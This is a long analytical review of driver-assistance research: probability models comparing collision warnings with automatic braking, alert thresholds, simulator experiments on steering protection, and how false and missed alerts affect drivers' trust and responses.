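Detecting more dangers hardly raises the share of alerts that are true. That share would still be about 9% if the system detected every danger instead of 95% of them. To make half the alerts true, the designers would have to cut the share of safe moments that the system misjudges as dangerous from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,500.

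Real alerts can be true even less often than this. Seaman, Gershon and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Associations between Forward Collision Warning Severity and Driving Context*, had analysts judge from video how likely a crash was at each of about 2,000 collision warnings in ordinary driving. A crash was possible and imminent in 4 of 1,790 warnings (0.2%) in the Range Rover Evoque and 5 of 243 (2%) in the Volvo S90. But only 38 warnings across both cars came when the analysts could find no relevant vehicle on the road. Most of the others were about a real vehicle, but a crash with it was unlikely. A driver may find such a warning unnecessary and still understand why it came, so it probably damages trust less than a chime on an empty road.

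### The cost of wrong braking

Inagaki and Sheridan say that wrong braking is worse than a wrong warning, but they do not put a cost on either. Costs are easy to add to their formulas. In the ten million moments above, the warning prevents 745 crashes and automatic braking prevents 931. Braking therefore prevents 186 more crashes, at the price of 9,799 wrong brakings in place of 9,799 wrong warnings, or about 53 for each extra crash prevented. Let *C* be the cost of a crash, *D* the extra cost of a wrong braking over a wrong warning, and *r* the probability that the driver responds to a warning. Automatic braking is then the better choice if

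*C* / *D* > (1 − *p*) × P("U" | S) / [*p* × P("U" | U) × (1 − *r*)]

With the invented numbers, automatic braking is the better choice only if the cost of a crash, *C*, is more than about 53 times the extra cost of a wrong braking, *D*. A crash easily costs that much more if a wrong braking is only a brief jolt on an empty road. But if one wrong braking in fifty caused an equally costly rear-end crash, *C* would be at most 50 times *D*, and the warning would be the better choice. The car makers' objection therefore depends on how often wrong braking leads to a crash.

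The figure of 53 is sensitive to the numbers behind it:

| Change to the example | Crash cost needed, as a multiple of *D* |
|---|---|
| None | 53 |
| Drivers respond to 95% of warnings | 211 |
| Drivers respond to 40% of warnings | 18 |
| The system misjudges 1 safe moment in 10,000 | 5 |
| 1 moment of inaction in 100,000 is dangerous | 526 |

The case for automatic braking is thus strongest when drivers ignore warnings and the sensors seldom mistake a safe road for a dangerous one. The calculation omits redundant braking, but this should matter little if Inagaki and Sheridan are right that such braking is rare.

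### Setting the alert threshold

The probabilities of a miss and of a false alert both depend on the *alert threshold*, the amount of evidence of danger that the system requires before it warns or brakes. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alerts, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, designers need better sensors or more time to collect evidence.

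Signal detection theory gives a rule for the best threshold when the costs are known. The system should respond when the evidence is at least this many times likelier in a dangerous situation than in a safe one:

[(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (cost of a false alert / cost of a miss)

If 1 situation in 10,000 is dangerous and a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alert, an alert is justified only when the evidence is about ten times as likely in a dangerous situation as in a safe one. The rarity of danger raises this threshold, and the severity of a crash lowers it.

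*Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan, 2026) gives an example from a golf cart with automatic brakes. When the radar finds a possible obstacle, a computer measures the share of pixels that lie on edges in that part of the camera image and confirms the obstacle if the share reaches a threshold. The table shows the errors in 317 test images, 159 with an obstacle and 158 without. The counts for the lowest and highest thresholds were calculated from the published rates.

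| Threshold | Obstacles missed | False confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0 | 143 |
| 0.025 | 1 | 80 |
| 0.080 | 29 | 24 |
| 0.150 | 85 | 5 |

Akula and his colleagues chose 0.025. In their driving tests, the cart braked in all 33 staged threats, but it also braked in all three sessions staged without a threat. Three sessions are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that putting the avoidance of misses above almost everything else can lead to unnecessary braking.

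By contrast, *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes an emergency brake that, in simulated conflicts with crossing traffic, braked in only 1.1% of the trials that needed no braking but missed 24% of the avoidable collisions. The designers accepted so many misses because the brake is a last-resort backup to the vehicle's main automation, which should handle most crossing traffic first. In a human-driven car, the driver has to catch those misses.

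No single threshold suits every driver, so manufacturers could let drivers choose their own. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, a 2017 study, concludes that its participants often could not identify the best setting. A driver can easily notice false alerts and turn the sensitivity down, but will rarely see the misses that result.

### Where the assumptions fail

The model does not account for time. Jones (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, calculated how far ahead a car must warn a driver travelling at 97 km/h towards a stationary object, if the driver brakes hard at 0.8 g. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 87 metres, and one who takes 3 seconds needs 128. Braking takes up only 46 metres in either case, so a system that brakes automatically and without delay can decide at least 1.5 seconds later than one that warns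 the driver.

The model gives a warning and automatic braking the same chance of being wrong, but in practice automatic braking can use later and better evidence. Suppose that waiting cuts wrong brakings to 1 in 5,000 safe moments, and that the harm from wrong warnings is small enough to ignore. A crash then has to be only about 11 times as harmful as a wrong braking for automatic braking to be the better choice. In the truck study by Grove and colleagues, the more urgent responses were correct more often. Automatic braking was followed by a situation that called for evasive action 31% of the time for one make and 60% for the other, compared with only 9% and 15% for the collision alerts that rank just below braking. Inagaki recommends using warnings and automatic braking in turn, as the emergency system in his 2011 chapter does.

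The model also does not define how long a "moment" lasts. If it is one second, the invented numbers produce a false alert about every 17 minutes of driving without braking, and a danger about every three hours, which is far too often. Real systems also make many linked judgements about the same object, and several require a detection to persist before they act on it.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for braking, where one sensor monitors the road and another the brake pedal. It is much less reasonable for lane changes, because what drivers do depends on the traffic. Drivers look in the mirror more when there is something to see, so a system that relies on mirror glances may infer an intention to change lanes just when the next lane is occupied. The system also has no glances to detect when drivers pull out without looking, and these drivers most need help. If it detected only half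 of their intentions, hard protection would prevent 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48 of their crashes, not 0.76.

The model's division of traffic into safe and unsafe is uncertain. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, found three definitions of when emergency braking is "required": when the driver would expect it, when a measure of risk is high enough, or when a collision would otherwise occur. Braking that is right under one definition can be wrong under another, so published rates of false braking are comparable only if they use the same definition. The model's division between drivers who act and drivers who do not is also too simple, because it leaves out drivers who brake too gently.

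Inagaki and Sheridan also assume that the system carries out every warning and braking action properly, and that braking always prevents the crash once the system has detected the danger and the driver's inaction. In *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without these systems in 13 US states. Cars with only a forward collision warning hit the vehicle in front 16% less often than cars without it, and cars that also had automatic braking did so 49% less often. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) put the reduction from automatic braking at 52% for 2021–2023 models. These results support the model's ranking of braking above warning, but the reductions are far below the 93% in the invented example. Some of the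 shortfall may come from drivers who had switched the systems off, since the researchers knew only what equipment each car was built with.

In the model, the ratio of the two effects equals the probability that drivers respond to a warning. With effects of 16% and 49%, that probability would be about a third, well below the example's 0.8, and the crash cost needed to justify braking would fall from 53 to about 16 times *D*. This estimate is rough because cars with only a warning may also have had poorer sensors.

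The model also assumes that false alerts don't affect the driver's response, although they can make drivers less willing to respond. If the response probability in the example fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the warning would prevent 37% of crashes instead of 74%. A system with a lower threshold can therefore detect more dangers but prevent fewer crashes, because it also gives more false alerts.

Finally, the model starts with a driver who has already failed to act, so it can't show whether the system made that failure more likely. The Japanese regulators worried that automatic braking would do this. With the invented numbers, 255 of 1,000 dangerous moments of inaction end in a crash with the warning, and 69 with automatic braking. Dangerous inaction would therefore have to be about 3.7 times as common with automatic braking as with the warning to cancel the advantage.

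## Simulator experiments on correcting a driver's error

Since the mid-2000s, Inagaki and his colleagues at the University of Tsukuba in Japan have used driving simulators to study how often drivers respond to a warning and how they feel about a car that acts in their place, neither of which the probability model covers. The experiments stage hazards that drivers are likely to miss. Inagaki and Sheridan summarise the early results as showing that warnings failed when drivers disregarded them, that drivers accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, and that they did not fully accept a hard block on a lane change, although it was better at preventing crashes. The simulated system never misjudged the traffic or the driver, so the experiments show warnings and interventions at their best. Even so, the published crash counts only partly support this summary.

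### Warning the driver or acting

The counts come from *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006), which tested ten students aged 21 to 24. The students drove at about 80 km/h on a simulated motorway with two lanes in each direction. Every three seconds they heard a simple sum and had to answer it aloud, a task meant to make them worse at anticipating the traffic. They all drove first without support. Half then drove with an auditory warning and then with automatic action, and the other half used the two in the reverse order.

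In one scenario, roadworks closed the student's lane while a faster vehicle approached in the overtaking lane, and the student could see it only by looking carefully over the shoulder. When the student started to steer across, the system either sounded the warning or cancelled the steering and held the car in its lane (hard protection). In another scenario, a fast car cut in ahead of the student and then braked sharply behind a slower vehicle. The system either warned the student or braked automatically. Each student encountered each hazard twice with each form of support.

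| Support | Crashes in 20 lane-change hazards | Crashes in 20 cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 7 |
| Warning | 1 | 2 |
| Automatic action | 3 | 0 |

After each form of support, the students rated how effective and acceptable it was. They rated the steering block as less acceptable than the warning, but not less effective. For the cut-ins, neither rating differed between the warning and automatic braking. Inagaki and Itoh concluded that the warning was better for the lane change and automatic braking was better for the cut-in.

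Differences as small as one crash against three, or two against none, could easily be due to chance. The comparison with unsupported driving is firmer, but the unsupported drive always came first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Students who have just hit a hidden car are also likely to obey the next warning more readily than a driver who has gone months without one. The three crashes with the steering block are odd because a hard block that never misjudges the situation should prevent all crashes. Inagaki and Itoh do not explain them, but the block may have come too late.

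In *Support by Warning or by Action*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) again compared a warning, automatic action and no support, and found that both kinds of support prevented accidents. Drivers accepted an action the system started by itself as long as it could not surprise them.

A year later the same three researchers tested soft protection. In *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (2008), they report that the warning and the soft protection both helped, but the warning sometimes failed to keep the driver safe, and a driver's incorrect reasoning could undermine the soft protection. A driver who wrongly believes the next lane is clear may take the stiff steering for a nuisance and push through it.

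### Resisting the steering or taking it over

Itoh and Inagaki (2013) focused on protecting lane changes in *Design and evaluation of steering protection for avoiding collisions*. Muslim and Itoh, in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, cite that work as part of the evidence that people readily accept a system when they keep final authority over it. Muslim and Itoh then compared soft and hard protection in a series of experiments. *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (2020), Muslim's doctoral thesis under the name Alzamili, describes these experiments in more detail.

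In the first experiment, 48 drivers had to overtake slow vehicles on a simulated motorway, sometimes with another vehicle in their blind spot. The simulator's screens did not show the blind spot, so drivers could not check it by looking over their shoulder. Half of the drivers had soft protection. When they steered towards the hidden vehicle, an alert sounded and the torque needed to turn the wheel rose from 1 to 9.6 newton-metres. On the simulator's 38-centimetre wheel, that is a force of about 50 newtons at the rim, roughly the most that Regulation 171 allows for overriding partial automation.

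The other half had automatic steering, a form of hard protection. It disconnected the steering wheel from the road wheels and kept the car in its lane, but the driver could still brake and accelerate. One tone sounded just before the system took over, another when the hazard had passed, and a third when the driver regained control of the steering.

The experimenters also staged two situations with hazards that neither system could detect, and did not tell the drivers about these limits. In one, a car came up from behind at 100 km/h. In the other, a motorbike in the blind spot triggered the system, and then the vehicle ahead, which the system could not detect, stopped suddenly. The table gives the number of crashes for each group in 48 encounters of each kind.

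| Hazard | Crash with | Steering resistance | Automatic steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the system's limits | Vehicle in the next lane | 6 | 0 |
| Within the system's limits | Vehicle ahead | 1 | 3 |
| Outside the system's limits | Vehicle in the next lane | 23 | 20 |
| Outside the system's limits | Vehicle ahead | 9 | 20 |

Automatic steering prevented every side crash with a vehicle it could detect, whereas some drivers with steering resistance still hit such a vehicle. When the hazard was outside the system's limits, both groups crashed often, and drivers with automatic steering hit the vehicle ahead more than twice as often as those with resistance. Drivers also accepted automatic steering more than resistance when the hazard was within the system's limits, and less when it was outside them.

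Muslim and Itoh also measured the largest angle to which drivers turned the wheel while the system was active. They treat a large angle as a sign that the driver did not understand the intervention and was working against it. Drivers with automatic steering turned the wheel further than those with resistance, and trusted their system slightly less. The angle is an imperfect measure because a driver whose steering wheel is disconnected can turn it a long way without feeling the car respond.

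In the second experiment, the systems also detected fast vehicles approaching from behind and vehicles partly visible in the side window or mirror. The researchers added an adaptive system that chose between the two kinds of protection. It steered automatically when the other vehicle was hidden in the blind spot and otherwise stiffened the wheel, to 5 newton-metres for a vehicle partly visible in front, 7 for one partly visible in the mirror and 9.6 for a fast one approaching from behind. Forty drivers, in four groups of ten, each met four hazards.

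| Support | Crashes in 40 hazards | Mean time to escape a side collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 3.15 s |
| Steering resistance | 10 | 2.55 s |
| Adaptive system | 5 | 2.07 s |
| Automatic steering | 0 | 1.16 s |

The ranking agrees with the probability model. Five crashes occurred with the adaptive system and none with automatic steering, yet drivers gave the adaptive system their highest ratings for trust and acceptance. They may not have known about this difference, since the experimenters gave no feedback when a collision occurred.

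### When a block removes the escape route

Inagaki (稲垣, 2018) objects to hard protection of lane changes because the driver may have a reason to steer that the system has no information about. *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent human-error accidents?") describes a driver behind a full petrol tanker that brakes without warning, and the driver cannot stop in time. The driver swerves towards the next lane without checking it. If a vehicle is approaching there, hard protection keeps the steering from responding. The startled driver turns the wheel harder and may hit the tanker while still trying to work out what is wrong. With soft protection, the driver can force the car across and accept the risk in the next lane.

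A system that detects the start of a lane change cannot reliably determine whether it is an error. The driver may not have seen the approaching vehicle, may have seen it and judged it far enough away, or may be swerving around an obstacle. Inagaki therefore considers soft protection the safer choice, but he accepts that it will not prevent the crash when the driver really is mistaken.

The sudden-stop scenario in Alzamili's first experiment closely resembles the tanker case. Braking alone was almost never enough to avoid the stopped vehicle, so the driver had to steer around it, and automatic steering prevented this while it was active. Drivers hit the vehicle ahead 20 times with automatic steering and 9 times with steering resistance, as Inagaki's argument predicts.

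Alzamili's figures don't prove this conclusively, though. They combine the sudden stop with the scenario of the fast car from behind, so the number of crashes due to the sudden stop alone is unknown. Drivers with automatic steering also braked later than those with resistance, and some may have crashed for that reason. Outside the system's limits, drivers with resistance, who kept control of the steering, still had 32 crashes of both kinds combined, compared with 40 for those with automatic steering. This gap is much smaller than the one for crashes with the vehicle ahead alone.

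In this scenario, the block was right at first because a motorbike was in the next lane, but it became harmful a moment later when the vehicle ahead stopped. A system that also monitored the road ahead could have braked or returned steering control to the driver, so part of the fault lies with a design that monitored only one side of the car.

### A month of practice

The third experiment tested whether drivers get better at working with the adaptive system. Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, brought 42 drivers to the simulator once a week for four weeks. The drivers faced the same four kinds of hazard in each session, 168 encounters in all, but had more preparation each time.

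| Session | Support and preparation | Crashes | Mean largest steering angle | Mean time to brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No support | 77 | 6° | 1.63 s |
| 2 | Adaptive system, two-page manual | 26 | 10° | 1.01 s |
| 3 | Adaptive system, 30 minutes with an illustrated manual | 8 | 3° | 0.79 s |
| 4 | Adaptive system, 30 minutes of practical training | 0 | 2° | 0.67 s |

A "crash" here means that the two vehicles came within one second of colliding at their current speeds, because the simulator's measurements could not always show actual contact. Some of the 77 crashes may therefore have been very near misses.

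The system made driving safer from drivers' first session with it, but at first it also made their steering rougher. Muslim and Itoh think this was because the drivers had not yet formed an accurate idea of what the system did. By the third session their steering was smoother than in unsupported driving, but the change from the first session was not statistically significant.

The benefit in the second session depended heavily on the hazard. For vehicles the driver could partly see, light to moderate steering resistance cut crashes from 21 to 1. For vehicles hidden in the blind spot, automatic steering cut them from 35 to 9. But for fast vehicles approaching from behind, crashes fell only from 21 to 16, even though the wheel reached full stiffness and the car also slowed down. Drivers could see these vehicles in the mirror but tended to underestimate their speed. Resistance seems to work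 well as a reminder to look again, but much less well when the driver has looked and misjudged the situation. This fits the weakness Inagaki and colleagues found in soft protection in 2008. With further training, crashes with fast vehicles fell to 7 and then to none.

Near-crashes, in which the vehicles came within one to two seconds of colliding, were harder to eliminate. They made up 46% of the encounters without a crash in the first session, 38% in the second, 19% in the third and 12.5% in the last. These percentages imply that the system and training together reduced the near-crash rate by 18% in the second session and 73% in the fourth, less than the 56% and 85% that Muslim and Itoh report. Of the 21 near-crashes in the last session, 18 involved the blind spot, where the car steered automatically but the driver still controlled its speed.

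Drivers' ratings of how well they understood the system rose with each session. Trust and acceptance rose from the second session to the third, then fell slightly in the fourth, a drop of borderline statistical significance. The ratings also became more alike. Muslim and Itoh interpret this as drivers settling on a more appropriate level of trust. That is hard to judge because the researchers assumed the system was completely reliable. It had just helped the drivers through a session without a crash, so trusting it slightly less hardly made their trust more accurate.

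Every driver took the sessions in the same order, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of training from those of practice. The drivers may also have learned to expect a vehicle in the overtaking lane. On the road, a driver might go years between such interventions and would have little chance to learn this way.

### Why drivers accepted braking but not the steering block

Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they were unable or failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. Automatic braking is an example of the first, and blocking a lane change is an example of the second. Another explanation is that drivers dislike hard blocking because they cannot overrule it, and would accept a softer intervention against the same lane change.

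The ten-student experiment cannot decide between the two. Its steering intervention was hard and also opposed the driver's intention, and it had no soft version for comparison. The two explanations do make different predictions about other comparisons:

| Comparison | If drivers resist being stopped | If drivers dislike only hard blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Soft protection and a warning, for the same lane change | Soft protection is less acceptable | Both are about equally acceptable |
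| Hard and soft protection, for the same lane change | Both meet resistance | Hard protection is clearly less acceptable |
| Hard protection against an action the driver did not intend | Drivers accept it | Drivers dislike it |

Alzamili's first experiment made the second of these comparisons, and its result doesn't easily fit either explanation. When the system could detect the hazard, drivers accepted hard protection more than soft. If they simply disliked hard blocking, they would have accepted it less. The other explanation can still hold if drivers who can't see into the blind spot regard the block as help with something they were unable to do. But the experiment had no group that received only a warning, so it can't show how much opposing the driver reduced acceptance of either kind of protection.

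Surprise is a third possible cause. The steering block in the 2006 experiment acted without telling the driver first, as at level 7 on Sheridan's scale. Alzamili's automatic steering sounded a tone just before it took over, as at level 6.5, and drivers readily accepted it within its limits. Inagaki and Itoh's second 2006 paper, *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation*, reports that drivers did not always appreciate an intervention when they failed to understand its purpose, even though it had greatly reduced accidents. Drivers can see why their car brakes behind a braking vehicle, but they have no such cue when the steering wheel stops working because of a vehicle they have not seen. Surprise fits all of these results, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to establish it as the cause. A direct test would give drivers the same hard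 block with and without an announcement.

The third comparison in the table needs a case in which the driver does something other than what they intended. In an example from Inagaki's 2018 essay, a driver in a car park means to brake but presses the accelerator hard. The car detects that it is in a car park, blocks the acceleration and applies the brakes. This is hard protection, but it does what the driver was trying to do. If drivers accepted it as readily as automatic braking, hardness alone could not be the reason they disliked the steering block.

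All of these experiments come from one university. Their systems erred only by missing hazards, never by blocking a lane change that was safe from the start. The acceptance ratings therefore come from drivers whom the car stopped only when another vehicle was in the way.

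## Experiments with false and missing alerts

The Tsukuba drivers heard no false alerts. Other laboratories have deliberately built false alerts into their systems, partly to test a prediction from Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance: false alerts should lower only compliance, and missed alerts only reliance.

An invented example shows why a driver who follows the odds would behave like this. Out of 1,000 situations, 100 are dangerous, and the system misses 5 of them. With 9 false alerts, 91% of all alerts are true, and with 180 false alerts, only 35% are. In both cases, less than 1% of the situations without an alert are dangerous. The extra false alerts therefore give the driver good reason to doubt an alert, but almost no reason to check the road more often when there is none.

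### Are compliance and reliance independent?

People do not quite follow this logic. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had participants monitor a system with the help of an imperfect automated aid. Misses lowered only reliance, as predicted, but false alerts lowered both compliance and reliance. Dixon and Wickens had found the same pattern in an earlier monitoring experiment.

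In a further laboratory experiment, with aids that were between 55% and 100% reliable, false alerts reduced compliance a lot and reliance a little, while misses reduced reliance a lot and compliance a little. In contrast, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the relation between reliance and compliance*, found that compliance in a visual search task was relatively stable and did not respond to irrelevant information, which for compliance means how often silence is wrong. This agrees with Dixon and his colleagues that misses do not affect compliance, so the main challenge to Meyer's prediction is that false alerts reduce reliance. Plausibly, they do so because people notice a false alert at once and lower their opinion of the whole system, including its silence.

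Gaze can show whether people check for themselves. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where people looked as they flew a simulated drone. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The researchers report results consistent with the compliance–reliance model.

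How people respond to alerts also depends on how easily they can check them. In one series of laboratory experiments, most participants left many alarms unanswered when no more than half of the alarms were true. This "cry-wolf effect" was much smaller when participants had access to information about whether an alarm was true. Drivers can often get that information by looking through the windscreen, so results from a control panel may not apply to driving.

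### False alerts and unnecessary alerts

*The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of alert that signal detection theory counts as false alarms, according to whether the driver can see a cause. A *false alert* has no visible cause and may come from sensor noise. An *unnecessary alert* has a visible cause, such as a car manoeuvring into a parking space, which the system treats as a hazard but the driver does not.

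Lees and Lee sort alerts into eight kinds by whether the designers intended them, whether the driver can tell what triggered them, and whether they help. A true alert meets all three conditions, a false alert meets none, and an unnecessary alert meets the first two but doesn't help. When a roadside object on a bend sets off an alert, the driver can tell why, but the designers did not intend the alert and it doesn't help.

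The experiment put 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 in a simulator for about 27 minutes, on city streets with a limit of 56 km/h. Each driver met 12 harmless events and 5 that would end in a crash if the driver did nothing. One group of 16 had no alerts, and a second had alerts only for the 5 dangerous events. A third had alerts for both the dangerous and the harmless events. The fourth had alerts for the dangerous events and 12 others that sounded 100 metres before or after a harmless event, so they seemed random. Drivers rated their trust from 1 to 5.

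| Alerts | Share that were true | Mean trust | Braked at the extra alerts | Mean speed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 of 5 | 3.3 | No extra alerts | No extra alerts |
| With unnecessary alerts | 5 of 17 | 3.8 | 82% | 12 km/h |
| With false alerts | 5 of 17 | 2.5 | 35% | 0.8 km/h |

The last two systems were equally unreliable by the usual count, yet drivers trusted the one with unnecessary alerts about as much as the accurate one. The 82% overstates how readily drivers complied, because the events themselves gave drivers reason to brake, and drivers in the other groups braked too. But drivers who received the unnecessary alerts braked more often than the other groups, so the alerts also had an effect.

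The difference carried over to true alerts. In the four dangerous events that developed gradually, drivers who had received unnecessary alerts braked more often than any other group. Drivers who had received false alerts slowed down less than those with accurate or unnecessary ones, and swerved more often, much like drivers with no system. The groups did not differ in the fifth event, in which a parked car pulled out suddenly. Collisions were rare in every group.

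Lees and Lee conclude that designers should put more effort into removing false alerts than unnecessary ones. That is encouraging for real cars, because nearly all the collision warnings that Seaman and colleagues examined were for a vehicle that was actually there. But Lees and Lee's experiment lasted less than half an hour, and drivers received 12 false alerts in about 16 miles. That is roughly 170 times the rate in a field test that the paper cites, which recorded 0.45 per 100 miles. Lees and Lee accept that drivers may come to find unnecessary alerts annoying over a longer period.

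Among the experiment's undistracted drivers, those with accurate alerts released the accelerator later in the dangerous events than those with unnecessary alerts or no system. Lees and Lee suspect that these drivers had learned to wait for the alerts because they had always been accurate. Confirming this would require a hazard with no alert, which the experiment did not include.

### Distracted, older and younger drivers

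Half of the drivers in each of these groups also searched lists on a touchscreen. Without a system, these distracted drivers were much slower to release the accelerator. With any of the three systems, even the one that gave false alerts, they reacted sooner. Even a poor alert can thus help a driver who is looking away, because it brings their eyes back to the road. Each combination of system and distraction had eight drivers, so the experiment could detect only large differences.

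*Imperfect vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers* measured how closely 43 people followed the vehicle ahead in a simulator while doing another task. Drivers left a longer gap in response to alerts from a less reliable system, but they came to over-rely on the alerts of more reliable systems and left shorter gaps.

Frequent false alerts had a more worrying effect in an experiment by Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues (2007), *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance*. Forty drivers aged 18 to 40 did sums on an in-car screen while the simulator produced threats from ahead and behind and gusts of wind that pushed the car out of its lane. Each driver made two test drives with 32 alerts each. Three-quarters of the alerts were true in one drive and one-quarter in the other. The researchers recorded braking, steering and acceleration.

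| | Mostly true alerts | Mostly false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| True and false alerts per drive | 24 and 8 | 8 and 24 |
| Correct responses to all alerts | 86% | 58% |
| False alerts that drivers correctly ignored | 98.3% | 60.7% |

At those rates, a driver would react wrongly to hardly any false alerts in the first drive and about 9 in the second. These reactions are induced commissions, and some involved hard braking or sharp steering, which could cause a crash in dense traffic. They also go against the prediction that false alerts lower compliance, since drivers obeyed a larger share of the false alerts when most alerts were false. Cummings and colleagues suggest that drivers reacted as a precaution, because a needless reaction had no consequences for them. This explains why drivers reacted to false alerts at all, but not why they reacted much more often in the second drive.

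Drivers also overestimated how well they could spot a false alert. Depending on the type of alert, 82% to 92% said they could, but by the objective measure 49% to 66% could. They responded more slowly to true alerts in the less reliable drive only when a vehicle was approaching fast from behind, which is the hardest of the hazards to check.

Cummings and colleagues write that drivers may be better off without advanced alerts than with ones that are often false. Their experiment cannot show this because every driver had alerts. The two experiments above suggest that even unreliable alerts can help when the driver is distracted, although neither measured how many needless emergency manoeuvres the alerts caused.

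Most of the drivers in these experiments were young. Cummings and colleagues cite a comparison of older and younger drivers by Cotte, Meyer and Coughlin (2001) among the evidence that unreliable systems lower acceptance, compliance and trust. The effect of age on this response is less clear. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) describes conflicting findings. Some experiments show that older adults are more inclined to overtrust automation, but in one survey 45.2% of people aged 60 and over expressed concern about automated vehicles, compared with 26.1% of those aged 18 to 29. Both findings could be right, since an older driver may be wary of a system when answering a questionnaire and still depend on it while driving.

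### One master alert or several separate alerts

Cummings and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to find out whether a car with several warning systems needs several sounds. Half the drivers heard the same tone for every hazard. The other half heard one tone for a threat ahead, another for a vehicle closing in from behind, and the sound of a rumble strip from the left or right speaker when the car drifted out of its lane on that side.

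A separate sound identifies the problem if the driver remembers its meaning, while a master alert only prompts the driver to look for a hazard. Mean response times with the two designs were almost identical (1.079 and 1.078 seconds), and 72% of responses were correct with each. Even the rumble, which indicated both the problem and its direction, had no measurable advantage over the single tone. Drivers with the master alert did slightly better at the sums when most alerts were false.

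A likely reason is that most of the hazards were easy to see once the driver looked up. The drivers had also practised with the sounds shortly before the test and then heard one every 30 to 45 seconds. On the road, a driver might hear a particular sound for the first time in a year and have forgotten what it means, and the master alert would then have an advantage. The experiment is less informative about cars that give two alerts at once.

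The drivers preferred separate alerts, according to the thesis behind the experiment, Ho (2006), *Integrating Automobile Multiple Intelligent Warning Systems*. A manufacturer that chose a design by asking customers would therefore pick separate sounds, which would not make drivers respond faster or more accurately.

### When the alerts suddenly stop

*What if it Suddenly Fails?*, by Mahr, Cao and colleagues, is the first driving experiment described here to stage a missed alert, which came after drivers had had time to get used to a system that never missed. The 32 drivers, aged 20 to 62, drove at 120 km/h on an empty simulated motorway with obstacles in or beside the road. They were told to change lanes if an obstacle was in the near lane, and to brake if it was in the far lane or at the roadside.

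The drivers first met 16 obstacles without assistance. In the long phase that followed, messages described each obstacle, its position and its distance. About 16% of these alerts were false, but every real obstacle came with one. At the end, two obstacles appeared with no message. As in the first phase, drivers could see them from 70 metres away, which gave them 2.1 seconds to react.

| Phase | Obstacles at which drivers failed to react correctly and in time |
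|---|---|
| No assistance | 19.1% |
| Working alerts | 1.4% |
| Missing alerts | 70.3% |

At the first of the two obstacles without an alert, 27 of the 32 drivers failed, and most of them did not react at all. At the second, all 32 tried to change lanes, but 18 still failed. Mahr and colleagues also used sudden drops in skin temperature to measure stress, and these drops were larger when the alerts were missing.

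This is direct evidence of induced omissions, because the same people had coped with four in five obstacles without the system. Some of the effect may come from the unusual task. The first missing alert was for an obstacle that called for braking, which meant the obstacle was probably not in the car's path, so a driver who had forgotten the rule might have seen no reason to brake. But in the unassisted phase, drivers failed at braking only 7% of the time. Fatigue may also have contributed, as the missing alerts always came last. The experimenters did not record gaze, so it's unclear whether drivers were looking away from the road or saw the obstacle and waited for a message.

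The quick improvement at the second obstacle suggests that one miss is enough to reduce reliance. Mahr and colleagues go further and argue that a system should be only about 75% reliable, so that drivers stay alert. Their own figures count against this if the errors are misses. If a system missed one hazard in four and drivers handled those hazards as well as they did without assistance, they would fail at 5.8% of all hazards (0.75 × 1.4% + 0.25 × 19.1%). With a system that missed one in a hundred, they would fail at only 2.1%, even if they did as badly at each missed hazard as they did in the experiment (0.99 × 1.4% + 0.01 × 70.3%). The more reliable system would lose its advantage only if it missed more than about 6% of hazards.

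### Trust after false and missing messages

Several newer experiments rely mainly on self-reported trust in the car. In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022) simulated Level 3 automation. Students played Tetris while the car drove, and handled eight takeover situations. All eight takeover requests were correct for one group, four of the eight were false for the second, and four were missing for the third. The students rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds.

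Mean trust was 7.97 with correct requests, 7.70 with false ones and 5.60 with missing ones. Only the missing requests lowered it significantly. This seems to conflict with Lees and Lee's finding that false alerts lower trust, but here a false takeover request interrupted a game, whereas a missing one left the car heading for a hazard while the student was looking elsewhere. The experimenters had also told each group in advance which error to expect, which may have made the false requests easier to forgive.

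Ayoub and colleagues also recorded gaze, heart rate and skin conductance, and used them to predict the trust ratings of the students with correct and missing requests. More looks at the road were associated with lower trust, as would be expected if drivers relied less on a system they trusted less. The best model predicted whether a rating was at least 5 with 81.6% accuracy, but always predicting a rating that high would have been right 78% of the time. Gaze and the other signals therefore gave some information about trust, but were far from a direct measure of it.

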